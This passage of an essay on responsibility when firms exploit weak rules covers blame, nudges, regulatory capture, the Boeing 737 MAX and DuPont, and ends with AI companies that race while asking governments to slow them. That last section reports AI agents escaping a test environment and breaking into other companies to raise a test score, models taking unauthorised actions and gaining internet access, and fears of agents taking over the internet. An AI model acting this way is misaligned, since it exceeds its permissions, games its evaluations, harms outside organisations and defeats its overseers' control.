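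Young meant her model to leave blame in place where someone has plainly done wrong. A factory owner who locks the fire exits is still to blame for the deaths, so the model doesn't clear the manager. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who wrote the book's foreword, objected that Young was too gentle with everyone else. If someone has a duty to help change an unjust system and a year later has done nothing, she has failed in that duty, and it is odd to say that she is not at fault. Young would criticise such people but not blame them, partly because she thought blame makes people defensive and distracts them from the problem. Nussbaum's objection is hard to answer when the people in question have a lot of power. A retailer that could have improved a factory and didn't looks much like the board that put off the permit.

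### Whether blaming individuals protects bad rules

In practical terms, Young's worry about blame is that people who are busy faulting individuals lose interest in changing the rules. Devitt reports an example from the political scientist Neta Crawford, who studied civilian deaths in war. Some of these deaths are the foreseeable result of rules of engagement, but militaries typically explain disproportionate harm to civilians by blaming a few "bad apples", which draws attention away from the rules.

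The behavioural scientists Chater and Loewenstein (2023), in *The i-frame and the s-frame*, think their own profession has made a similar mistake. The i-frame treats a social problem as a matter of individual behaviour, while the s-frame focuses on the system of rules and institutions. An i-frame policy helps people play the game better without changing its rules. For instance, an energy company can enrol customers in a green tariff unless they opt out. In a Swiss trial, more than 85% of households stayed on such a tariff, but Chater and Loewenstein point out that these tariffs mostly reallocate existing green electricity instead of producing more.

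Such "nudges" often have little effect. Published studies report an average effect of 8.7 percentage points, but the average was only 1.4 across 126 trials by two large nudge units in the United States, covering 23 million people. Chater and Loewenstein make the more serious charge that i-frame policies weaken support for better ones, and that companies promote them for this reason.

They base the charge partly on a psychological claim, that people treat responsibility as divisible, so giving more to one cause leaves less for the others. One of the two papers they cite for this, Chockler and Halpern's, reports no experiments and defines a measure that doesn't divide up a fixed total. They have better evidence from experiments on policy. In one, 70% of participants supported a carbon tax when it was the only option, but 55% did when they could also choose a green-energy nudge. In another,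 the nudge reduced support from 45% to 26%, while an unrelated nudge about retirement savings had no effect, so people were not simply reluctant to adopt two policies at once. When researchers told participants how little the green nudge would achieve, support for the tax recovered.

*Costly Distractions* (Hagmann, Liao and colleagues, 2023) reports two experiments on responsibility with 1,800 people. Those who read about policies aimed at individuals, such as awareness campaigns, were more likely than those who read about taxes and mandates to hold individuals responsible for solving the problem. They were also more likely to give money to a group that educates individuals than to one that seeks reform.

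But other researchers have looked for crowding out and not found it. Ghasemi, Almasi and colleagues (2025), in *Exposure to individual climate solutions does not reduce support for systemic solutions*, asked 303 Iranians and 308 Australian students to rate ten climate policies. Some saw mostly lifestyle changes and others mostly government measures. In a further experiment, about 600 Australian adults either saw only one kind of policy or took a science quiz. What people had read made little difference to their support for government action or to how much responsibility they gave the government. Ghasemi and colleagues suggest that earlier results may have differed because participants had to think up their own policies before judging responsibility, which could have kept them focused on what they had just read. However, the Australian adults who met more individual solutions in daily life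 were slightly less supportive of climate policy.

The effect therefore seems real in some settings and avoidable in others. Some behavioural scientists who have advised governments say they always meant nudges to work alongside taxes and regulation. In *How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support for climate policies*, Raimi (2021) recommends telling people accurately how much an action achieves and presenting it as a step towards a larger goal.

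All these experiments concern ordinary people asked to save energy or put money aside. The evidence on blaming banks for exploiting weak rules points the other way. In *Banklash*, Culpepper, Jung and Lee ran survey experiments with 27,673 people in six countries to see how news about bank scandals affects opinion. CORDIS, the European Union's service for research results, reports that reading about the scandals reliably increased support for financial regulation by making people angry. In a summary of the work, Culpepper (2021) says that the most consistent shifts came from coverage that connected the scandals to political capture, meaning politicians serving the banks instead of the public. That coverage gave readers reason to blame both the banks and the rule-makers, and they became more willing to change the rules. But Culpepper and Lee's book *Billionaire Backlash*, as Prospect describes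 it, treats such outrage as a temporary opening for new laws, so legislators who would rather keep a bad rule may only have to wait for it to fade.

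## Powerful players who shape the rules they play by

The rules-of-the-game defence assumes that the player did not help make the rules. That is true of a newcomer that finds a gap in the river permit, but not of a dye works that persuaded the authority not to impose a volume cap. Most large firms fall between the two, and some of the ways they influence rules weaken the defence much more than others.

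### How strong players shape the rules

Lobbying and campaign money most weaken a firm's defence that it played by the rules when the firm asked for the loophole it later used and probably wouldn't have had it otherwise. A firm that lobbied only on an unrelated rule keeps that defence, even if one objects to lobbying in general.

Firms also supply expertise, since regulators often can't judge a new product without help from the company that designed it. Reiss (2014) argues that calling every close relationship between industry and regulator "capture" overlooks benefits such as the information firms provide. Answering a regulator's questions honestly doesn't weaken the defence. But a firm that hid facts the rule-makers needed to foresee the harm can't rely on premise 4, that they could have foreseen it.

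The effect of companies hiring their regulators is harder to assess. In January 2011 Meredith Baker, a member of the US Federal Communications Commission, voted to let the cable company Comcast buy NBC Universal. Four months later she announced she was leaving to work for Comcast. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Carpenter and Moss treat cases like this as grounds for suspicion rather than proof, like a quarrel between a father and son days before the father is murdered. The prospect of a private job can even make officials stricter. Ed deHaan and colleagues found in 2015 that lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission who later joined private firms had, on the whole, pursued companies more aggressively, perhaps to show off their skill.

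Firms sometimes write the rules themselves. In 2008 Congress required toys to meet a previously voluntary safety standard that manufacturers had helped draft. A firm that drafts a standard is a rule-maker and is responsible for any gap it knowingly left, while competitors that only follow the standard are not.

A firm with operations in many countries can choose which country's rules apply to it. A shipowner can register a ship in Liberia or Panama, and Google sent its profits through Ireland. Such a player hasn't written the rules, but it can hardly complain that anyone forced them on it. Governments that compete for its business also have a reason to relax their rules.

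Finally, a firm can move faster than the rule-makers. In 1975 a Formula 1 team introduced a six-wheeled car because the rules didn't specify the number of wheels, and the sport's governing body later required four. Schneier thinks such fixes are easier when one body is in charge, but Uber dealt with hundreds of city governments. By the time many of them acted, a ban would have angered thousands of passengers. A company that deliberately moves faster than the rule-makers can't fairly blame them for being slow, though in the first months nobody may know what a good rule would be.

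### Stigler's theory and a stricter test

In 1971 the Chicago economist George Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation*, argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for its benefit. The state can take people's money and forbid them to do things, which no firm can do. Stigler listed four favours an industry might want from the state: subsidies, limits on new competitors, measures against substitute products, and help in fixing prices. He expected established firms to prefer limits on new competitors to subsidies, because they would have to share subsidies with every newcomer. For example, the board that controlled American air routes had not let in any new major airline since 1938.

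Industries get their way partly because they have few members. Stigler estimated that America's oil import quotas cost $5 billion a year, or about $25 per American, too little for most people to write to Congress about. He thought the refiners would have been equally happy with $2.5 billion in cash, which would have been $25 million a year each if there had been 100 of them. ProMarket (2021) traces this part of the theory to the economist Mancur Olson, who had argued that small groups organise more easily.

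Stigler tested the theory on trucks, which were taking freight from the railways in the early 1930s. Every state limited the size and weight of trucks. Texas and Louisiana allowed a load of 14,000 pounds on a truck that served one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Across the country, weight limits were looser where farms had more trucks, where the railways mainly carried goods over long distances and had less to fear from trucks, and where the roads were better.

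These three factors explained about half of the variation in the limits for four-wheel trucks. For six-wheel trucks they explained only a quarter, and the effect of good roads was not statistically significant. The results suggest that both the railways and farmers had influence, but a legislature that cared only about the public would also have kept heavy trucks off weak roads.

Stigler thought that people should infer the purpose of a law from who gains by it. Carpenter and Moss object that every regulation makes somebody better off, so anyone who looks for winners will find some. They reserve the word "capture" for regulation that an industry, by its own intent and action, has repeatedly turned away from the public interest and towards its own. Someone who alleges capture should therefore do three things:

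1. Give an account of the public interest that is specific enough for others to show it is wrong.
2. Show that policy moved away from that interest and towards what the industry wanted.
3. Show that the industry deliberately pushed for the change, effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

For the first step, Carpenter suggests in ProMarket that one can look for the public interest in the statutes that Congress has passed.

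Much of the familiar evidence fails this test. In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek the repeal of the law that created a federal railway commission, because the commission could be made "of great use to the railroads". The letter shows only what one interested observer expected, though scholars have often quoted it as proof of capture. Likewise, the dye works may welcome the lack of a volume cap in its permit, but perhaps the authority never thought of one. The charge against the works is much stronger if officials drafted a cap and dropped it after the works threatened to close.

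Capture also comes in degrees. Suppose a rule written without industry pressure would bring the public a net benefit of £10 million a year. If lobbying cuts the benefit to £4 million, Carpenter and Moss call this weak capture. If lobbying turns the benefit into a loss of £2 million, the capture is strong, and the public would be better off with no rule or a completely different one. They suggest that weak capture is common and strong capture much rarer. Even weak capture undermines the defence of a firm that uses a gap it lobbied for.

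### Whose preferences American policy follows

In 2014, the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page looked beyond particular industries. They collected 1,779 proposed changes to American policy that pollsters had asked the public about between 1981 and 2002, and checked whether the government made each change within four years. They then compared these outcomes with the views of people on median incomes, people richer than 90% of the population, and 43 powerful interest groups. In the table, a higher figure means that policy followed the group's preferences more closely.

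| Whose preferences | Each group considered alone | All three considered together |
|---|---|---|
| People on median incomes | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Affluent people | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

Ordinary people often got the policies they wanted, but apparently because affluent people wanted them too. The government adopted a change 18% of the time when about one affluent person in five supported it, and 45% of the time when four in five did. Business groups also seemed to have nearly twice as much influence as mass-membership groups.

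Critics replied that the opinions of the two income groups were so similar that statistics could not reliably separate their effects, and that the model explained only about 7% of the variation in outcomes. In 2017 Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien found in the same data that majorities of middle-income and affluent people agreed on about 90% of the proposals. On the 185 where they disagreed, the affluent got their way 53% of the time and the middle-income group 47%.

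That is a small advantage, and a household at the 90th percentile, which earned about $146,000 in 2012, is not comparable to Boeing. The finding about interest groups is more relevant to firms and less open to this criticism. But an average over 1,779 proposals can't show that a particular company obtained a particular rule, so anyone who blames a company for its influence still needs the kind of evidence Carpenter and Moss ask for.

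### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX was a new version of an airliner first approved in 1967. Its larger engines made it less stable in some conditions, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. The plane had two sensors to measure the angle of its nose to the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one at a time. On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS more than 20 times on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and the plane crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, a faulty sensor also triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, and the plane crashed, killing all 157 people on board and bringing the total deaths to 346.

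The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify that a new airliner is safe, but the law lets it delegate part of the work to the manufacturer's own employees. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the FAA at first delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks to Boeing (about a third), and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91 (87%). Boeing paid the employees who represented the FAA in this work. In a company survey that year, 39% of respondents reported feeling "undue pressure".

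Boeing also controlled much of what the FAA knew. In 2013 Boeing staff planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because presenting it as new might bring "a greater certification and training impact". One of the Boeing employees representing the FAA agreed. Training mattered because Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million a plane if its pilots needed time in a simulator. In March 2016 managers approved a more powerful MCAS. Within hours, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds, but Boeing knew that one of its test pilots had taken more than ten to respond to MCAS in a simulator and had called the result "catastrophic".

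The committee's Democratic staff, who wrote the report, blamed Boeing for bad design and concealment, and the FAA for "grossly insufficient oversight". Both had suggested that the certification complied with the regulations. The staff did not accept this as an excuse and took it as evidence that the regulations were defective.

None of the report's six groups of findings concerned Congress, although Congress had authorised the delegation. In October 2018, weeks before the first crash, Congress passed a law that made it harder for the FAA to take back delegated work, after lobbying by Boeing and other manufacturers. The law came too late to affect the MAX's certification in 2017. In December 2020, however, Congress required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA.

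Other inquiries assigned responsibility differently. Indonesian investigators listed nine factors in the Lion Air crash, including a badly calibrated sensor, poor maintenance records, the crew's response, and the design and certification of MCAS. An expert committee appointed by the US transportation secretary thought the delegation system was basically sound.

The House staff attributed the FAA's failures to regulatory capture. Their best evidence is that FAA managers had overruled the agency's engineers on safety questions at Boeing's request. But Boeing also concealed MCAS from the FAA, which is evidence against capture, because a company has less need to deceive a regulator that does what it wants. American airlines also had only one passenger death from 2010 to 2018, so the system as a whole was still protecting the public. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, this looks like weak capture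 combined with deception.

Either is enough to defeat the defence. Boeing couldn't say that the FAA should have foreseen what Boeing had hidden from it, and some of Boeing's conduct broke the rules. In January 2021 the Justice Department charged the company with conspiracy to defraud the United States. Boeing admitted responsibility for the acts of two employees who had misled the FAA about MCAS, and the department agreed to defer the prosecution. In 2022 Judge Reed O'Connor ruled that the passengers were victims of this crime because it had directly harmed them.

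Individuals faced lighter consequences. Prosecutors charged nobody at the FAA and only one person from Boeing, Mark Forkner, the former chief technical pilot for the 737. His lawyers called him a scapegoat, and a jury acquitted him in March 2022. Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, lost his job in December 2019 but left with about $62 million. He later paid $1 million to settle a claim that he had misled investors, but did not admit to doing so.

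The Justice Department's *United States v. The Boeing Company* records that the case against the company took five more years. In May 2024 prosecutors found that Boeing had broken the 2021 agreement by failing to run a proper anti-fraud programme. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but O'Connor rejected the deal that December. In May 2025 the department agreed to drop the charge in return for $1.1 billion in payments and other commitments. Fortune (2025) reports that the department thought a jury trial would be risky. O'Connor dismissed the case in November, although FlightGlobal reports that he wrote that the agreement "fails to secure the necessary accountability". Some of the families appealed, but the Fifth Circuit held in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026) that it had no power to decide whether the dismissal served the public interest.

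The agreement included $444.5 million for the families, or about $1.28 million for each person who died. *Boeing 737 MAX Victim-Fund Payments Set To Begin* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the payments were about to start that September, on top of an earlier $500 million fund. A month earlier, a federal jury had awarded $29 million to the family of one passenger, according to Law360's *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash*. In September 2025, the FAA resumed some delegation by letting Boeing certify some of its own finished planes in alternate weeks, according to Jalopnik's *Judge Allows DOJ To Drop Criminal Charges Against Boeing Over Fatal Crashes*.

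### Why power may bring more responsibility

Many people think that a company like Boeing has more to answer for than a small firm that does the same thing. Their argument can be set out in five steps:

1. The more harm a party can prevent at a reasonable cost, the more it ought to prevent.
2. A strong player can often prevent more harm than a weak one by changing its own conduct.
3. A strong player can also influence the rules, and so what everyone else does.
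4. A party that knowingly helps to make or keep a bad rule shares responsibility for the harm the rule lets through.
5. So a strong player has more to answer for than a weak one that makes the same move, especially if it shaped the rule.

Step 1 is close to Young's view that power is a ground for responsibility. It gives the strong player a duty, and the player is to blame only if it neglects that duty without a good excuse.

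Step 2 is often a matter of arithmetic. Suppose ten dye works share a river, and the fish die if more than 50 units of dye enter it in a day. The largest works discharges 60 units and the other nine discharge 4 each, making 96. If the largest stops, the total falls to 36 and the fish live, whereas stopping one of the others only lowers the total to 92. The others are also too small to take over many of the largest one's customers, so its owner can't easily argue that somebody else would have done the same.

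Steps 3 and 4 depend on what the company did. A large company can lobby hard and lose, or the authority might have left the cap out of the permit without being lobbied. In either case, the lobbying added little to the harm, though it still shows that the company knew about the gap and wanted to keep it. If the lobbying worked, the company is responsible for the rule, much as an official would be, and also for using it.

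Power increases what a firm ought to do, but size is not itself a fault, and someone still has to show that the firm fell short. A small repair firm in Florida had rebuilt the faulty Lion Air sensor, and the FAA later withdrew its licence for years of inadequate records and procedures. That firm had far more to answer for than Boeing's blameless suppliers, even though they were far more powerful.

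Firms also have a right to speak about policy. American railways ran a publicity campaign against trucking firms in the early 1950s, partly through groups that appeared to be independent, and persuaded Pennsylvania's governor to veto a bill allowing heavier trucks. The truckers sued, but in 1961 the Supreme Court held that competition law did not forbid the campaign. There is good reason to protect lobbying, since legislators need to hear from the people a law will affect. But like the dye works' permit, this protection only limits what the state may punish, and leaves open whether the railways were right to disguise who was speaking. A firm that argues openly and accurately for a rule is much less to blame than one that hides its evidence, even if both get the rule they wanted. Heath would go further and say that firms should never oppose rules that correct market failures.

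Competition can also constrain a strong firm as much as a weak one. In July 2011 American Airlines, a loyal Boeing customer, ordered 260 planes from rival Airbus, and Boeing decided to update the 737 instead of spending years designing a replacement. This helps explain why Boeing was in a hurry, but not why MCAS relied on one sensor when the plane already carried two, or why the manual didn't mention MCAS. Boeing's gross profit was nearly $20 billion in 2018, so a safer design would hardly have ruined it. Competition excuses only the choices a firm couldn't afford to make differently, and a rich firm has fewer of those.

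### Whether asking for stricter rules is enough

Some powerful firms say they want tougher rules and will change once everyone has to. Such support meets Heath's condition for pleading competitive pressure, but the plea is still only an excuse.

Support for strict rules can also be self-interested. Suppose a new safety test costs every manufacturer £1 million a year. A company that sells 10 million units pays 10p a unit, while one that sells 100,000 pays £10 a unit and may have to close. Conversable Economist (2022) reports that the economist Sam Peltzman sees this effect in American drug testing and in the banking reforms of 2010, which drove many small banks out of business. Such rules may still be worth having whatever a firm's motive for supporting them, but a self-interested firm can claim less credit for making a sacrifice.

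What a firm does when supporting regulation goes against its interests helps show whether its support is sincere. A sincere firm backs a particular bill rather than regulation in general, and doesn't privately pay lobbyists to weaken it. It also takes the precautions it can take whatever its rivals do. Boeing, for example, could have told pilots about MCAS without a new law.

The chemical company DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, is a mixed case. From 1986 it supported international limits on these refrigerants, which destroy the ozone layer, but it kept selling them. When three senators asked it to stop in early 1988, its chief executive refused, saying that the science did not justify it. A few weeks later, after scientists reported new evidence of ozone loss, the company announced that it would phase them out. Although DuPont expected to profit from substitutes, its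 support for a treaty probably did more for the ozone layer than stopping on its own would have done, because other firms made the rest of the world's CFCs. But DuPont could have supported a treaty and also stopped selling CFCs, so it is still responsible for those it sold while it waited.

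## AI companies that race and ask governments to restrain them

In 2026 several companies that build the most capable AI models took a position much like DuPont's on CFCs. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, warned that people could lose control of systems like theirs, asked governments to slow the whole industry down, and went on building. They rely on premise 3, since a company that slows down alone may only fall behind, and on premise 4, since governments could slow everyone down together. They don't argue, as the manager of the dye works might, that their conduct is right because the rules allow it.

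### From a staff petition to a White House accord

Anthropic was the first of these companies to ask for a way to slow AI development, writing on 4 June that the world should "have the option to slow or temporarily pause" it. OpenAI had argued the day before that democratic governments must set the rules, "not private companies acting alone", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents, programs that pursue a task with little supervision, had escaped from a locked test environment and broken into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. That month more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition urging Washington to support an international system for slowing AI development. They wrote that "intense competitive pressure" keeps any one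 company from slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* also reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped shape the wording, so the petition was partly the work of a company it would restrain.

By September, former researchers' warnings had spread widely and some employees had resigned. Altman told his staff that OpenAI might try to arrange a voluntary pause with its rivals, as Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), in which he gave two reasons for slowing down now. The first was that AI models had begun to do much of the work of building their successors, so progress was accelerating. The second was his fear that within 6 to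 12 months a group of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the whole internet.

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). The one-page document commits them to "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. President Trump called it "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

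On 3 December, officials and the companies agreed on the accord's first deadlines. Each company must set up an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December, though there is no penalty for missing the deadline, as Faisal (2026) points out in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*. Standards for the companies' controls and reviews by their boards are due in January, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

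### What each company would do alone

Three days before the companies accepted those deadlines, Amodei published a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), and Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a memo, *People must remain in control of the future*. Each document mixes steps the company is taking with requirements it wants imposed on everyone. The table separates the two and includes steps the companies took earlier in the autumn.

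| | Did or promised alone | Made conditional on rivals or governments |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Gives outside evaluators access like an employee's; delayed training its next model by at least six weeks; will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research on its successors | Common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress; a compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days; government power to block training or releases; coordination with China |
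| OpenAI | Paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days; held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra | Shared limits on how far AI may surpass people; proof of adequate safeguards before each new threshold |

Anthropic's 14-day waiting period is less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei wants Congress to impose, which shows how much the company has left to the law. The waiting periods are meant to stop a new model from immediately speeding up work on the next one. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes the 14 days as an experiment and a small first step.

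OpenAI's memo contains one commitment that does not depend on anyone else. Altman and Brockman write that they would rather never build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, than give up human control of the future. But as Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they don't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. The commitment is hard to break because it doesn't specify a stopping point. Commenting on the memo, the education writer Stephen Downes (2026) read it as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

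### What the pauses show about premise 3

Anthropic has already tested the claim that no company can hold back alone. It stopped training some unreleased models for several weeks in the summer, after two incidents in which its models acted without authorisation (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). It also moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work, and each team had to meet set criteria before going back, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

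OpenAI also paused some training over the summer, then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) explains that a research model had gained limited access to the internet. On 28 September OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems told the Associated Press that the model had become more persistent but "didn't quite meet the bar" for avoiding unauthorised behaviour (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

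These pauses made a difference regardless of what rivals did. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access, which makes another escape like July's less likely. Premise 3 was never a good excuse for that escape, because no rival would have broken into Hugging Face if OpenAI's agents had not. A company's failure to contain its own models is like the manager's failure to tell his operator what was in the tank. The premise applies better to the overall speed of the race, which one company's pause may hardly affect.

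OpenAI says its September pause came "at a real competitive cost", but gives no figure. The pause clearly came nowhere near ruining the company. While it was still in force, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from investors, at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Altman also put off selling shares to the public until the company could "make confident safety decisions".

Anthropic postponed pretraining (the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data) from November to January. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If a company leads its nearest rival by three months, six weeks is nearly half its lead. If it leads Chinese companies by 6 to 12 months, six weeks is roughly an eighth to a quarter of that lead.

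The real loss is probably smaller. A company can use the same chips for later stages of training or for research while pretraining waits, so its next release may slip by less than six weeks. Readers of a LessWrong post on the delay (StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*) asked whether Anthropic had sacrificed anything, since it might have just finished a round of pretraining and been due for a gap. Another reader replied that an employee would expose a fake pause. The evaluators Anthropic has let in could answer that question more reliably, if they are free to publish what they find.

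Anthropic announced the delay less than two weeks after its shares started trading, so Milton Friedman might have objected that Amodei was spending shareholders' money. But Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, whose directors may weigh a stated public purpose against profit, and its shareholders could have known that when they bought.

Both companies held back for weeks and stayed at the front of the industry. This disproves the strongest version of premise 3, that any slowdown is futile or fatal. It doesn't show how much ground a company would lose by pausing alone for a year, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic were both slowing down that autumn, so each lost less ground to the other than it would have lost to a rival at full speed.

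### Why they don't stop

Critics ask why the companies don't stop if they believe their own warnings. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *AI leaders beg* that some people at OpenAI and Anthropic also want to stop training new models altogether, and that many think their strongest internal models can no longer be safely released.

Amodei calls stopping "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the technology will bring great benefits, especially in medicine, and that a company can build it safely. He adds that if Anthropic ever came to think otherwise, "we would stop". A company that would stop if the danger were great enough can stop without its rivals, so Amodei's case for continuing depends on his judgment that the risk is acceptable. He has to answer for that judgment whatever his rivals do.

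In the past year, Anthropic has moved towards citing its rivals' conduct to justify its own. In 2023 it promised not to train a model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. It dropped that promise in February 2026, and its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that commitments by one company made little sense if competitors were racing ahead. The Next Web's timeline of Anthropic's warnings and conduct includes this change. It also records that the company withheld its most powerful model from the public, called for an industry slowdown and then released the model. Anthropic added safeguards before that release, so the sequence alone doesn't prove hypocrisy, but the company did loosen its own rule while asking for rules that would bind everyone.

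The argument that a worse company would take Anthropic's place also needs care, because many companies can develop AI at once, whereas George the chemist was offered a single job. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the Chinese companies train their models whether or not Anthropic does. Anthropic keeps none of them out by taking part, so to justify taking part on these grounds, it has to show that its presence makes them behave better.

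Amodei calls his account of how this works a "Race to the Top". When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He gives no figures, and rivals may have had other reasons for copying Anthropic. Amodei also admits that a company does most to improve its rivals' practices when it is in the lead, and that leading speeds up the whole field. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), objects that Anthropic is running two races at once and drawing its rivals into both. He considers this a bad tradeoff because he thinks even Anthropic's best practices are "woefully inadequate".

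One of the LessWrong readers used hypothetical numbers to argue that a careful AI company should stay in the race. In the example, there is an 80% chance that things go well if the careful company builds the most advanced AI, and a 60% chance if anyone else does. If the company has an even chance of building it first, staying in the race gives a 70% chance of a good outcome, the average of the two, while dropping out gives a 60% chance.

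But this assumes that the other companies would race just as hard without it. If its departure took enough pressure off them to raise their chance of success from 60% to 75%, dropping out would be better. All these figures are guesses by people whose careers and shares depend on the answer. Still, the calculation shows that a company cannot justify staying in the race by saying "someone worse would win" without some estimate of how much it speeds the race up.

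OpenAI offers a different reason for continuing. Altman and Brockman write that competition drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. On Heath's account, benefits to outsiders like these make a competition healthy. They are good reasons to have several AI companies, but they don't justify methods that put outsiders at risk, and the owners of Hugging Face had not agreed to let it be used as a test site.

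The companies also cannot blame all their mistakes on competition. Basu mentions a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models started breaking into other organisations' computers. If the report is right, OpenAI could have acted on those warnings without waiting for a law or a treaty.

### Why the companies want a law, and Washington doesn't

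The companies' best argument for regulation is that a rule can make holding back the better choice for everyone, as in the dye works table. Amodei writes that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law", and Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, has said there is no way forward without regulation. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has endorsed a proposal by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep AI under human control.

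Antitrust law also makes it harder for companies to agree on limits among themselves, because it exists partly to stop competitors from agreeing to hold back products. Amodei says that some useful kinds of coordination would need government support. This legal obstacle partly excuses the lack of a binding agreement, but companies can ask the US Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge one. In the accord, rivals did at least make promises alongside each other at the president's invitation.

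After OpenAI's September pause, Trump said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was "leading China by a lot" and meant to stay ahead. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, adds that Trump thinks fears about AI are exaggerated. He has promised not to "stifle" a technology that he expects to eclipse the Industrial Revolution. When he presented the accord, he praised "tremendous self-policing", as Basu reports. The vice president said the administration would rather work with AI companies than regulate them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. A new federal task force, intended partly to prevent "overregulation", has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to an AFP story in the Deccan Chronicle (2026).

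Competition with China is the most serious of these reasons, and the companies use it too. If American developers stopped for two years, Chinese ones might well overtake them, and a Chinese government that led in AI could use it in ways that Americans would have no say in. But this argument only limits how long a pause can safely last, and a country that leads "by a lot" can safely pause for longer than one with a small lead. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei makes much the same point, that the American advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. However, if AI is now speeding up its own development, the lead could shrink faster than it used to, since a few lost weeks might compound.

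The United States and China have also begun to cooperate in a limited way. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in September to share information about AI dangers, and their governments are setting up a hotline for reporting incidents.

The American government meets at least two of the four conditions for a rule-maker's fault. It plainly has authority over American companies, and it can't claim ignorance after so many warnings. Amodei asked the Senate for regulation as early as July 2023. The two sides disagree about whether the government has a workable remedy. VandeHei and Allen complain that eleven weeks after Amodei's September essay there were "no new laws, no real enforcement". Eleven weeks is very little time to pass a law, but the government has had three years since Amodei's request to the Senate.

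AI companies are partly responsible for governments' difficulty in keeping up with them. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the ancient tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. The comparison fits Congress, but the companies decide how fast they develop AI. Slow government would be a poor excuse for a company that made no effort to slow down, as slow city councils were for Uber. The six-week delay therefore counts in Anthropic's favour.

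The accord also makes it harder to separate players from rule-makers. When Sacks says that the companies are accepting responsibility for safety, he means that they have taken on policing themselves. If they have, they are rule-makers as well as players, and they can't later say that someone else should have written the rule. The government is still responsible too, because it chose to give them the task. In Bartling and Fischbacher's experiment, people who delegated a decision avoided most of the punishment for it, which may be one attraction of this kind of accord.

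### Whether the companies are trying to capture the rules

Sacks calls Amodei's plan for legislation "regulatory capture". He argues that audits and evaluators are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", especially labs that sell one family of models. But he says the rules would be unworkable for the many small custom models businesses are starting to use.

This argument has some merit, since fixed costs weigh most on small firms. A limit on the pace of progress could also keep the current leaders ahead, because rivals would struggle to overtake them without going faster. Amodei himself wrote in September that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

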